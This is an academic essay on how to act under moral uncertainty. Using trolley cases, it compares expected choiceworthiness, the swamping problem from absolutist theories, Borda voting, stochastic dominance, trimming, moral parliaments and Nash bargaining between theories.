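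Whether a cut-off of 0.004 is a mistake or the right response to a thousand deaths depends partly on the kind of deontology the agent has credence in. If it is a threshold theory on which saving 100 lives is enough to justify a killing, it favours pushing too, and neither theory overwhelms the other. Suppose p is 0.1, and she has 0.6 credence in this threshold theory and 0.3 in an absolutist one. At X = 1,000, she is 70% sure that she ought to push, so she should push even under My Favourite Option, which ignores stakes. Many real deontologists may be in this position. Tarsney cites a claim by Ron Aboodi and coauthors that hardly any secular deontologists today are absolutists, though he also points to Michael Huemer's credible list of apparent exceptions.

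The swamping is real for someone who is 99% sure of absolutism. But the cut-off is so low mainly because the constraint has such a small score. On the current scale, pushing a man to his death is only as bad, if deontology is true, as four deaths are if consequentialism is true. Few absolutists would accept that comparison. Multiplying the deontological row by 1,000 raises the cut-off at X = 1,000 from 0.004 to 0.8. An agent who is shocked by the lower figure should therefore re-examine her comparison before faulting the averaging.

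A larger multiplier only postpones the problem, since on any finite scale some number of lives would justify pushing at any p above zero. It is hard to object to this in principle without giving up MEC's main attraction. Makins (2025) observes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are two aspects of the same feature. Anyone who wants a 10% chance of a grave wrong to outweigh a 90% chance of a trivial one already accepts that less probable theories may sometimes prevail. She can still think that one in a million is too improbable, but then she needs a reason for having a cutoff.

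### Any credence in an absolute ban

In the most extreme case, an agent represents absolutism by assigning killing a value of minus infinity, so the constraint against killing outweighs any number of lives saved. She must then refuse to kill one person to save the population of the world, even if she is 99.9% sure of consequentialism.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. It seems obvious that he should lie, but MEC forbids it if lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory.

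Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, considered either accepting the conclusion or denying that anyone should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. If Doug's credence were zero, no evidence could ever change his mind, yet he can easily imagine evidence that could, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. Even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists.

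Accepting the conclusion is no better, because MEC may not yield one. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten. Telling the truth then averages minus infinity too, so MEC can't rank his options. If he also has some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, the averages are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues write that the problem "simply breaks MEC".

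One could break the deadlock by choosing the option whose chance of being infinitely right most exceeds its chance of being infinitely wrong. Baker finds this implausible because finite considerations would no longer count. Suppose an agent on the footbridge has 0.2% credence in an absolute ban on killing and 0.1% in an absolute duty to save lives. She would have to let the people on the track die, however many there were, and the other 99.7% of her credence would not affect her decision.

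### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite values cause the same problem under factual uncertainty. For example, nobody should give zero credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Decision theorists have no wholly satisfactory solution to this, but MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever works best for factual uncertainty will also work best for moral uncertainty. In that case, swamping is not a special objection to MEC.

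Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. The most familiar one is to put a limit on how good or bad anything can be. An agent who is unsure about morality can't assume that every theory has such a limit, because a consequentialism that adds up everyone's welfare has none. She could instead convert each theory's scores into utilities that do have a limit, and then average the utilities. One of Baker's formulas is U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), an S-shaped curve that leaves small scores almost unchanged and keeps every utility between −100 and 100.

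In the two-option case, an infinitely bad killing then counts as −100. With five people on the track, the agent should push if p is above 0.96, so a small credence in absolutism no longer decides the matter. With 1,000 people, the cut-off falls to about 0.50, and it stays there with a million, because a thousand deaths already count as almost exactly −100. The cap also distorts choices that don't involve killing, since the agent would prefer a 98% chance of a million deaths, which counts as −98, to a certainty of a thousand deaths, which counts as almost −100.

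Baker gives an example in which 100,000 points are at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another. Intuitively, an agent with 49% credence in the first theory and 51% in the second should follow the first. After the conversion, both amounts count as 100, so she follows the second. A higher cap would fix this example, but similar ones would arise closer to the new cap.

Baker adds that the agent may be unsure whether to cap her response at all. If she weighs the capped rule against MEC by how much is at stake according to each, the stakes are infinitely higher according to MEC, so it overwhelms the capped rule just as one moral theory overwhelmed the other. She could avoid this by holding that she ought to follow the correct decision rule, whether or not she knows which it is. Baker thinks this may be workable, but it means being an externalist about decision theory while rejecting externalism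 about morality.

Another approach is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false. If a stranger offers astronomical rewards in exchange for your wallet, you may know that he is lying, even if you wouldn't put the probability at exactly zero. But hardly anyone can claim to *know* that absolutism is false. Baker adds that the universal scale defended by MacAskill and colleagues supplies more theories that can overwhelm the others, since every theory has amplified versions that give the same verdicts with larger numbers. Suppose an agent has 0.1% credence in a theory that multiplies the deontological row by a million, and the rest in consequentialism. She should then push only if doing so saves more than about 4,000 people, even though neither theory assigns infinite value to anything. Adding an amplified consequentialism would favor pushing, and her decision would then depend on the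 balance between two theories she hardly believes.

### The Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues add two replies that apply only to moral uncertainty. One is that absolutist theories may not assign quantities to options at all. On this reading, Doug's absolutist ranks lying below telling the truth, but there is no fact about how much worse lying is, so there is no infinite number to include in an average. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. The agent multiplies the points each theory gives an option by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results.

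In the three-option case, with more than two people on the main track, the points are as follows.

| | Push one man | Divert onto two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 2p | 1 | 2 − 2p |

Diverting always scores a total of 1. Pushing beats it when p is above 0.5, doing nothing beats it when p is below 0.5, and all three options tie at exactly 0.5. The Borda rule therefore never selects diverting as the sole winner. It does prevent absolutism from dominating the decision, but here it gives the same verdicts as My Favourite Theory. For example, an agent whose p is 0.49 does nothing and lets a thousand people die rather than divert the trolley onto two.

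Diverting loses because ranks don't reflect that it is nearly the best option on both theories. The agent could use Borda points for absolutism only and keep the consequentialist numbers, but she would again need a common scale. If she equalises the variances, she diverts at X = 1,000 when p is between about 0.37 and 0.998. This restores diverting as a hedge, but it is still a form of normalisation, and adding a million people to the track would barely change either bound.

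### Two ways of comparing Doug's theories

The other reply accepts that lying is infinitely worse than failing to save a life if absolutism is true, but disputes how absolutism is compared with utilitarianism. The argument so far has assumed that saving a life matters equally on both theories, which makes the absolutist's objection to lying infinite by utilitarian standards. Doug could instead suppose that *lying* is equally bad on both. Saving a life then matters infinitely less on absolutism than on utilitarianism, so a small credence in absolutism no longer stops him from lying.

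MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more intuitive but aren't certain of it, so they recommend that Doug divide his credence between the two. Each of their scores has two numbers, and the second only breaks ties. Saving the ten lives is worth 10 on utilitarianism, and the lie counts for −0.1. Both numbers are zero for telling the truth on every theory, so the table gives only the scores for lying.

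| Theory | Score for lying |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, if saving lives matters equally on both theories | (0, 9.9) |
| Utilitarianism, if lying matters equally on both theories | (99, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) |

The second row has a 99 because lying there subtracts 1 from the first part of the score and saving the ten adds 100. If we average the first numbers, weighted by Doug's credence in each theory, he should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. If he has 1% credence in absolutism, about 0.01% credence in this utilitarianism is enough.

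The same calculation gives a threshold for the two-option case. Let a be the agent's credence in absolutism, and let q be her credence in the version of consequentialism on which any death is as bad as the absolutist thinks killing is. If pushing would save X people, she should push when q × (X − 1) is greater than a, or equivalently when X is greater than 1 + a/q. If a is 1% and q is 0.01%, she should push when it would save more than 101 people.

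This verdict is more sensible than letting everyone on Earth die, but swamping still occurs. With 100 people on the track, the agent must still stand by, although she is 99% sure that she ought to push. The version of consequentialism that has nearly all her credence can only break ties, and the outcome depends on the ratio between two very small credences. She is unlikely to know whether her credence in an unfamiliar version of consequentialism is 0.01% or 0.001%, but the lower figure raises the number of lives required from 101 to 1,001. MacAskill and colleagues also acknowledge that two-part scores may not fit the universal scale they defend elsewhere.

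### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance instead of averages. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second has any chance of paying $2. Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option, because whatever level of value one might cite in its favour, the alternative is at least as likely to reach it.

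His main example is a man who has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If promises bind absolutely, helping her dominates going to the game once the probability that he promised reaches 0.5. The argument is the same whether he has forgotten what he said or doubts that a promise made under strong painkillers is binding.

We can also apply it to the footbridge case. Suppose that keeping an absolute constraint is better than anything of finite value, and that breaking one is worse than anything of finite value. The table gives the chance that each option turns out at least as good as each possible result, for an agent with 0.5 credence each in absolutism and consequentialism.

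| | Constraint broken | X deaths | One death | Constraint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Push one man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Doing nothing dominates pushing because it is at least as likely to reach any given level and more likely to reach some. The agent therefore must not push, even to save a million people. But if her credence in absolutism is below 0.5, neither option dominates, so the argument doesn't determine what she should do. At 0.49, for example, pushing has a 0.51 chance of being at least as good as one death, while doing nothing has only a 0.49 chance. Pushing still doesn't dominate, because it has no chance of reaching the top level.

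This result depends on treating obedience to the constraint as enormously good. That is natural for keeping a promise, but less natural for not killing anyone, since most people avoid killing every day without effort. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 if absolutism is true, and that an option's score depends on the lives it saves if consequentialism is true. Pushing then has a chance p of being worth X − 1, while doing nothing has no chance of being worth that much, so doing nothing dominates only if the agent is certain of absolutism.

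The agent must also be sure of the finite values. If there is a one-in-three chance that the large man's body won't stop the trolley, pushing looks worse even to a consequentialist. Doing nothing then dominates once the agent's credence in absolutism reaches 0.4. Tarsney derives the same 0.4 threshold for a man who thinks his team has a one-in-three chance of losing.

Tarsney's cases contain an option that is certainly permissible, whereas on the footbridge either option might be wrong. The argument therefore needs the consequentialist reasons for pushing to be finite. If the agent's credence in an absolute duty to save lives is at least as high as her credence in the absolute ban on killing, *pushing* dominates, because the infinite values at least balance out and one death is better than X deaths. Unlike MEC, dominance reasoning can therefore give a verdict when there are infinite values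 on both sides.

Tarsney shows that the argument also works for a constraint with a very large finite weight, such as 9,001 points for keeping it and −9,001 for breaking it. On the footbridge, this version holds only if X is no more than 9,001. If X is larger, letting the X people die could be worse than breaking the constraint, so doing nothing no longer dominates.

A more general difficulty is that the limit is 0.5 for every absolute constraint, from white lies to killing. Tarsney admits that a judge should worry about punishing someone even if the probability that the person is innocent is 0.49 rather than 0.51. He replies that avoiding dominated options is a minimum requirement, and that deontologists may have other grounds for greater caution. He also reports that when an agent is very uncertain about the overall value of her options, the limit can fall close to zero and can vary with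 the seriousness of the wrong. But he tentatively holds that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. If so, an agent whose credence in absolutism is 0.49 may rationally push or stand by, whether five people or five million are on the track.

### Trimming extreme scores

Statisticians commonly discard a few extreme values to stop them from distorting an average. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, apply this method to moral theories. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under their deontological theory, on which the robot must save a person in immediate danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right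 −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, the left room averages −100.99 and the right −11.98, so under MEC the robot goes right.

Szabo and colleagues call a method fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that then determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. For each option, their alternative discards the theories that score it lowest, up to a total credence of k, and those that score it highest, up to the same total, then averages the remaining scores. This method is fanatical at levels above k, but not at k or below. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median score, and ranking options by it isn't fanatical at any level below 0.5.

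Trimming is crude when there are only two theories. If k is 0.1, an agent ignores a theory in which she has 0.1 credence or less, and otherwise she uses plain MEC. If she has 10% credence in a theory that says killing the man is infinitely bad, she pushes him to save two people, but at 11% she may not push him even to save a billion. The median follows whichever theory has more than half her credence. Szabo and colleagues accept that reducing fanaticism makes a method less sensitive to stakes, and favour moderate trimming as a compromise.

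The verdict can also depend on how the agent counts her theories, a fault shared by My Favourite Theory. Suppose p is 0.84, the remaining 0.16 is in a deontology on which pushing scores −1,000 and doing nothing scores 0, and k is 0.1. If she counts this deontology as one theory, she keeps all of it and needs to save 192 people to justify pushing. If she divides it into two slightly different versions with 0.08 each, she discards one of them and needs to save only 97.

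### What the agent would want if a theory were true

Makins thinks swamping arises because MEC takes its numbers from the wrong place. Decision theory is normally about how people can best satisfy their own preferences, but MEC uses the values that moral theories assign. Makins proposes that the agent instead ask how strongly she would want each option *supposing that* a given theory were true, and then average those desires:

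Expected desirability of A = p × (her desire for A if consequentialism is true) + (1 − p) × (her desire for A if deontology is true)

All these desires belong to one person, so they share a scale even if the theories do not, and they need not be infinite. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of consequentialism and 1% sure of absolutism. If consequentialism were true, she would want to avoid each death with a strength of 1. If absolutism were true, she would want to avoid pushing with a strength of 50 and would be indifferent to doing nothing. Pushing then averages −1.49, against −4.95 for letting five people die, so she should push. If she were instead 10% sure of absolutism, pushing would average −5.9, against −4.5 for letting the five die, so she should not push.

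On Makins's view, one theory can still swamp the other for someone whose desires really are extreme, but he sees nothing wrong with letting such desires guide her. An obvious objection is that his method is too permissive, since a person who would care little about killing even if it were absolutely wrong can give the constraint against it very little weight. He answers that she may deserve moral criticism for her desires without being irrational in how she pursues them.

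Makins's account is a reasonable account of one kind of rationality, but it doesn't solve the problem for the agent on the footbridge. She wants to know what a morally conscientious person with her beliefs would do. If such a person cares about each option exactly as much as the theory implies she should, her desires are as extreme as the theory's values, and that theory again overwhelms the other. If she may care less, the account leaves her to decide how much less.

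### Reckless, timid or intransitive

All these remedies have drawbacks, and a result Nick Beckstead first developed in his 2013 doctoral thesis helps explain why. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

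Anyone who compares such gambles must therefore do one of three things:

- She can be *reckless*, and give up something good and certain for a minute chance of something good enough.
- She can be *timid*, and sometimes refuse a slightly less probable prize however much larger it is.
- She can be *intransitive*, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before while denying that the last is better than the first.

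MEC at face value is reckless about lives, since any credence p in consequentialism above zero justifies pushing if X is large enough. Baker's cap makes the agent timid, so she prefers a 98% chance of a million deaths to the certainty of a thousand. Trimming has a similar fault with credences. If k is 0.1, an agent whose p falls from 0.101 to 0.1 stops counting consequentialism, and no increase in X can compensate for that drop.

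Even an agent who is confident that the true moral theory is timid will be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory, given some assumptions about how she ranks gambles. The first is that she and all her theories rank gambles by expected value, each with its own values. The second is that she never goes against her theories when they are unanimous, and that if some are indifferent she sides with the rest. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her values are a weighted sum of her theories' values, with every weight above zero. If there is no limit to how good things can be on one of those theories, there is no limit in the sum either.

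An agent who uses Baker's cap avoids this conclusion by breaking the unanimity rule. Consequentialism ranks a thousand certain deaths as better than a 98% chance of a million deaths, and deontology ranks the two equally because she kills nobody either way. She chooses the gamble even though neither theory ranks it higher.

If, as recklessness implies, a large enough finite good can outweigh a sure thing at any probability above zero, then so can an infinite good, which is better still. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same reasoning applies to infinite evils. An agent who lets the number of lives decide the matter at any p above zero will therefore struggle to explain why a tiny credence in an infinitely bad killing shouldn't decide it too. She can deny that absolutism involves infinite values, but she can't object merely that the theory is improbable.

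Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, though they think the paradox makes it fair to take that option more seriously. They also find timidity and recklessness deeply unpalatable. Moral parliaments and bargaining models limit swamping by tying a theory's influence to the agent's credence in it rather than to the size of the values it assigns, but any that rank gambles like the devil's must also be reckless, timid or intransitive.

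## Convening a moral parliament

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide. A theory in which she has 1% credence gets 1% of the delegates, even if it assigns killing a value of minus infinity. She doesn't need a common scale for the theories, because no delegate has to compare one theory's values with another's.

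### From a blog post to a procedure

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom described it briefly in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), where he called it a kind of metaphor and admitted it was a bit "under-determined". His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on other issues to win the one they care about most. She might then give part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

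Newberry and Ord's fuller version has five steps:

1. The agent allots the seats. If p is 0.6 and there are 100 seats, consequentialism gets 60 and deontology gets 40. If her credences involve fractions of a percent, she imagines a larger parliament.
2. She puts her options to the delegates as a motion. Newberry and Ord rely on common sense to decide which motions are worth putting.
3. The delegates negotiate. They may trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.
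4. Each delegate casts one vote, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this "proportional chances voting".
5. The agent does whatever received the most votes. No lottery takes place, but the delegates don't know that.

Bostrom's post already included the pretend lottery. Members of a real parliament would soon realize the lottery was fake, but the agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates never do.

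### Why the delegates negotiate

Under an ordinary majority vote, 60 consequentialist delegates could ignore the other 40. The pretended lottery gives the 60 a reason to compromise, because they could lose. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) explains the effect with a group of ten people. Six favour option A, four favour B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. If the majority gets its way whenever talks fail, the six will block C and get A. If a randomly drawn ballot decides the matter instead, the six face a 40% chance of B and the four face a 60% chance of A, so both groups would rather settle for C.

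Diverting corresponds to C in the three-option case. Suppose X is 5 and p is 0.6. Without a deal, the consequentialist delegates vote to push and the deontological delegates vote to do nothing, so they all expect a 60% chance of pushing and a 40% chance of doing nothing.

| | Value of the lottery | Value of diverting |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−5) = −2.6 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 0 = −2.4 | −1 |

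Both sides prefer diverting to the lottery. They agree to vote for it, and the agent diverts the trolley.

The agreement has to be binding, though. When a consequentialist delegate switches from pushing to diverting, or a deontological delegate switches from doing nothing to diverting, one percentage point of probability moves, so the delegate's own side loses 0.01 and the other side gains 0.03. Each side does best if only the other side switches, so delegates who can't rely on one another will all vote for their favourites. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, make the general point that drawing a random ballot gives voters no incentive to support a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. They propose letting voters make commitments that take effect only if enough others support the same compromise.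 Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals without explaining why the delegates keep them. But if an agent can stipulate that her delegates misunderstand the voting rule, she can presumably also stipulate that they keep their promises.

### A thousand people on the track again

Suppose for now that the delegates either all agree to divert or all vote for their favourites. Voting for favourites produces a lottery worth −p − X(1 − p) to the consequentialists and −4p to the deontologists. Diverting is worth −1 to the deontologists, so they prefer it when p is above 0.25. It is worth −2 to the consequentialists, so they prefer it when p is below (X − 2)/(X − 1), which is 0.75 when X is 5 and about 0.999 when X is 1,000.

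| Method | Diverts at X = 5 when p is between | Diverts at X = 1,000 when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.999 |
| MEC, scores as they stand | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.001 and 0.75 |
| MEC, equal variance | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.22 and 0.999 |

With five people on the track, the parliament diverts at the same credences as MEC. With a thousand, the extra deaths give consequentialism more weight under MEC, so an agent whose p is only 0.2 diverts the trolley. In the parliament, they instead weaken the consequentialist delegates' bargaining position, because those delegates have more to lose from the lottery. When p is 0.9, a 10% chance of a thousand deaths is enough to make the 90 consequentialist delegates give up pushing, so the agent kills two people instead of one. When p is 0.2, the 80 deontological delegates value the lottery at −0.8 and diverting at −1,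 so they refuse to divert, and the agent lets a thousand people die.

The 90 delegates make their concession to avoid a danger that doesn't exist, since the agent was always going to follow the larger number of votes. A defender can reply that the pretence is there to produce such concessions, because a majority that knew the real rule would never make any. That is a fair answer when the compromise is good on both theories. It is less satisfying when an agent who is 99% sure of consequentialism kills an extra person because her delegates feared losing to the other 1%.

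### No middle course

When the only options are pushing and doing nothing, any change that helps the deontologist delegates harms the consequentialist ones. No deal can benefit both sides, so the larger party wins. The agent pushes if p, the agent's credence in consequentialism, is above 0.5 and does nothing if it is below, however many people are on the track.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss a similar case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. You can save two strangers from a trolley by pushing George, whose heavy backpack would help stop it. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. A real lottery would give George a 10% chance of being pushed. If you instead take the more likely option, as Newberry and Ord recommend, you leave him alone. One of the three philosophers finds the real lottery plausible, and another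 finds it "wildly unattractive".

Leaving George alone seems right, but the rule that protects him ignores what is at stake. In 2014, members of the web forum LessWrong tried to formalise the model in the discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One of them objected that in a single choice between two options, any parliament would apparently follow the slightly more likely theory, even if far more was at stake according to the other. Excluding such cases wouldn't help someone with one important decision to make on her deathbed. The commenter preferred to let the strength of the delegates' feelings count, but with only two options that requires comparing the theories. Another participant suggested adding dummy motions that the agent would never carry out, to give the delegates something to trade.

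Greaves, in the talk slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion about a version based on bargaining theory. It responds to the stakes when there are many options, but not when there are only two. Newberry and Ord say that a parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, and they are right if the delegates can compromise or trade votes across decisions. In a plain footbridge case the delegates can do neither, and the parliament is as insensitive to stakes as My Favourite Option.

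### Compromises that MEC passes over

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC can't. They imagine two options. The first is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on another, and the second is the reverse. Neither seems acceptable, and something in between would intuitively be better. They plot the options on a graph, with one theory's scores on each axis, and draw a straight line between the two extremes. MEC never selects an option below that line, because at any credences and exchange rate at least one of the extremes has a higher average. They add that MEC selects compromises on or above the line only within a narrow range of credences and exchange rates. They think a parliament can do better in both regions.

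The claim about options below the line fails if the delegates maximise expected value. Suppose X is 5, but diverting would now kill three people, and deontology scores it −3 as a graver wrong. This puts diverting below the line between pushing and doing nothing. The consequentialist delegates prefer diverting to the lottery only if p is below 0.5, and the deontological delegates only if p is above 0.75, so they never both prefer it. The lottery is a point on the line, and since the line slopes downwards, anything better than the lottery for both sides must lie above the line.

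The delegates might accept this compromise if they disliked risk. Suppose each side squares its losses, so that a score of −5 counts as −25. At p = 0.6, the lottery is then worth −10.6 to the consequentialists and −9.6 to the deontologists, while diverting is worth −9 to both, so they agree to divert. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program for dividing charitable funds between projects, includes attitudes to risk in its delegates' worldviews. Heitzig and Simmons prove their main result about consensus without assuming that voters maximise expected utility, and point out that voters who dislike randomness will try even harder to agree.

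But risk aversion doesn't give the parliament an advantage over MEC, because an agent could apply MEC to the squared losses too. She would then divert when p is between 0.36 and about 0.47. Squaring the losses moves the compromise above the line, where either method can select it. Greaves makes a related point about hedging, which MEC can also recommend if each extra unit of value counts for less than the last. To select options still below the line, the parliament would need different rules, such as a fallback worse than the lottery or a vote in which delegates approve anything they find tolerable.

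It isn't clear that the agent should want such options. Newberry and Ord themselves describe a good compromise as one that leaves all parties almost as happy as if they had got their own way. An option like that lies well above the line. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which two options each score 1 on a different theory and 0 on the other, while a third scores 0.7 on both. With these scores, both sides prefer the third option to the lottery when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and MEC selects it over the same range.

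The parliament's advantage above the line is also smaller than it looks. In the three-option case, the parliament diverts at exactly the credences at which MEC would divert if the theories were scaled to make the gap between diverting and the worst option equal on both. When X is 5, both gaps are already 3 points, so the two methods agree. When X is 1,000, the consequentialist gap is 998 points, and multiplying the deontological row by 998/3, or about 333, gives MEC the parliament's range of 0.25 to 0.999. The same relation holds for any two theories with opposed favourites and a single compromise above the line.

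So in these cases the parliament doesn't produce any compromises that MEC can't. But it doesn't require the agent to choose a scale, which is some advantage because a badly chosen scale can leave little room for compromise. For example, when X is 5, multiplying the deontological row by 10 narrows MEC's range for diverting but leaves the parliament's unchanged.

### Other methods as voting rules

Newberry and Ord also use the parliament to compare the earlier methods. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option their theory permits. MEC corresponds to range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. Under both voting rules, delegates must vote honestly and may not make deals. Each way of comparing theories becomes a restriction on the scores, such as requiring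 delegates to use a common scale or to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

| Method | Voting rule | p = 0.6, X = 5 | p = 0.9, X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides | Push | Push |
| My Favourite Option | Honest approval voting | Push | Push |
| MEC, scores as they stand | Honest range voting on a common scale | Divert | Push |
| MEC, equal range | Honest range voting from 0 to 1 | Divert | Divert |
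| Moral parliament | Negotiation before a pretended lottery | Divert | Divert |

The comparison makes some familiar faults easier to see. To apply My Favourite Theory, the agent must sort the delegates into parties, and Sophie went wrong at this step when she divided her utilitarianism in two. In a parliament with individual votes, her 60 utilitarian delegates vote to kill one and save ten whether they belong to one party or two. But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the framework could count against their proposal. If a parliament can imitate every other method, the agent learns little from the idea of a parliament until someone specifies the rules.

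### What the rules leave open

In a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified what that meant, and that they had no rule for setting the agenda. In her slides, Greaves asks which bargaining and voting procedures the model uses. Newberry and Ord answer the question about voting, but Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the two don't say which formal model of bargaining is appropriate. Newberry and Ord concede that a full specification may be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government. They also warn that a parliament's preferences can run in a circle from one choice to the next.

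Newberry and Ord's own main example shows how easily one can misjudge what a parliament would do. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Of her 100 delegates, 40 represent a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 represent one that counts all vertebrates, 10 represent one that counts all animals, and 20 represent a ban on eating pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the curry is the worst option for the 40 human-centred delegates, so they would prefer any lottery that gave the pie or the linguine a chance. Arguing that they should give way because they have so little to lose means comparing stakes between theories, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary.

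The pretended lottery can also backfire by splitting the vote. Suppose there are two men on the footbridge and either could stop the trolley. Thirty delegates want to push the older man, 30 want to push the younger, and each group thinks the other's choice would be nearly as good. The remaining 40 delegates think both acts equally wrong and vote to do nothing. The 60 expect a 60% chance of a rescue whether or not they agree on one man, so they don't try to agree. Doing nothing then gets the most votes, and the agent lets everyone on the track die, which most of the delegates consider by far the worst result. Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested approval voting, or a series of elimination rounds in which the delegates forget each earlier vote.

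Even the three-option case is less settled than the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 suggest, because the rules don't prevent partial deals. Suppose X is 5 and p is 0.2. The 80 deontological delegates won't all vote to divert, but the 20 consequentialists could offer to vote for diverting instead of pushing if some deontologists joined them. Compared with the original lottery, both sides gain from any deal in which diverting gets between 27 and 79 votes and doing nothing gets the rest. The agent diverts if the deal gives diverting 51 votes, but lets five people die if it gives diverting 49.

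If the delegates can make partial deals and never miss a chance to make both sides better off, the rules determine what the agent does at some credences but not at others.

| p, when X is 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 0.125 to 0.375 | Do nothing or divert, depending on the deal |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Divert |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | Divert or push, depending on the deal |
| Above 0.875 | Push |

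At p = 0.6, diverting therefore wins the most votes under any such deal. But over half the range of credences, the agent needs to know which deal the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, and Kaczmarek and colleagues, work this out using the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining.

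## Bargaining between the theories

With a moral parliament, the agent often has to guess which deal her delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the guess with a formula. They drop the voting, imagine one bargainer for each theory the agent takes seriously, and apply a standard result from bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people share the gains from cooperating.

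### How the model works

The agent lists her theories, her credence in each, her options and each theory's score for each option. The options include lotteries, such as pushing the man with probability 0.3 and otherwise doing nothing. A theory's score for a lottery must be the average of its scores for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

She also needs a disagreement point, which says what each theory gets if the bargainers fail to agree. When a union negotiates with a firm, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory verdicts. One candidate gives each theory its worst result among the undominated options. In the three-option case with X at 5, consequentialism's worst result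 is −5, from doing nothing, and deontology's is −4, from pushing. No single option has both scores, but she uses them only as a baseline.

A theory's gain from an option is its score for the option minus its score at the disagreement point. An option is eligible if neither gain is negative. The Nash bargaining solution is the eligible option or lottery with the highest value of:

(consequentialist gain)^p × (deontological gain)^(1 − p)

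Nash had a reason for multiplying the gains. He proved in 1950 that, for bargainers of equal standing, the product is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list:

- Changing the units of either side's scores makes no difference.
- No available deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option they would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.

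Multiplying the gains also favours even deals. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt include the exponents to give more influence to theories the agent finds more credible.

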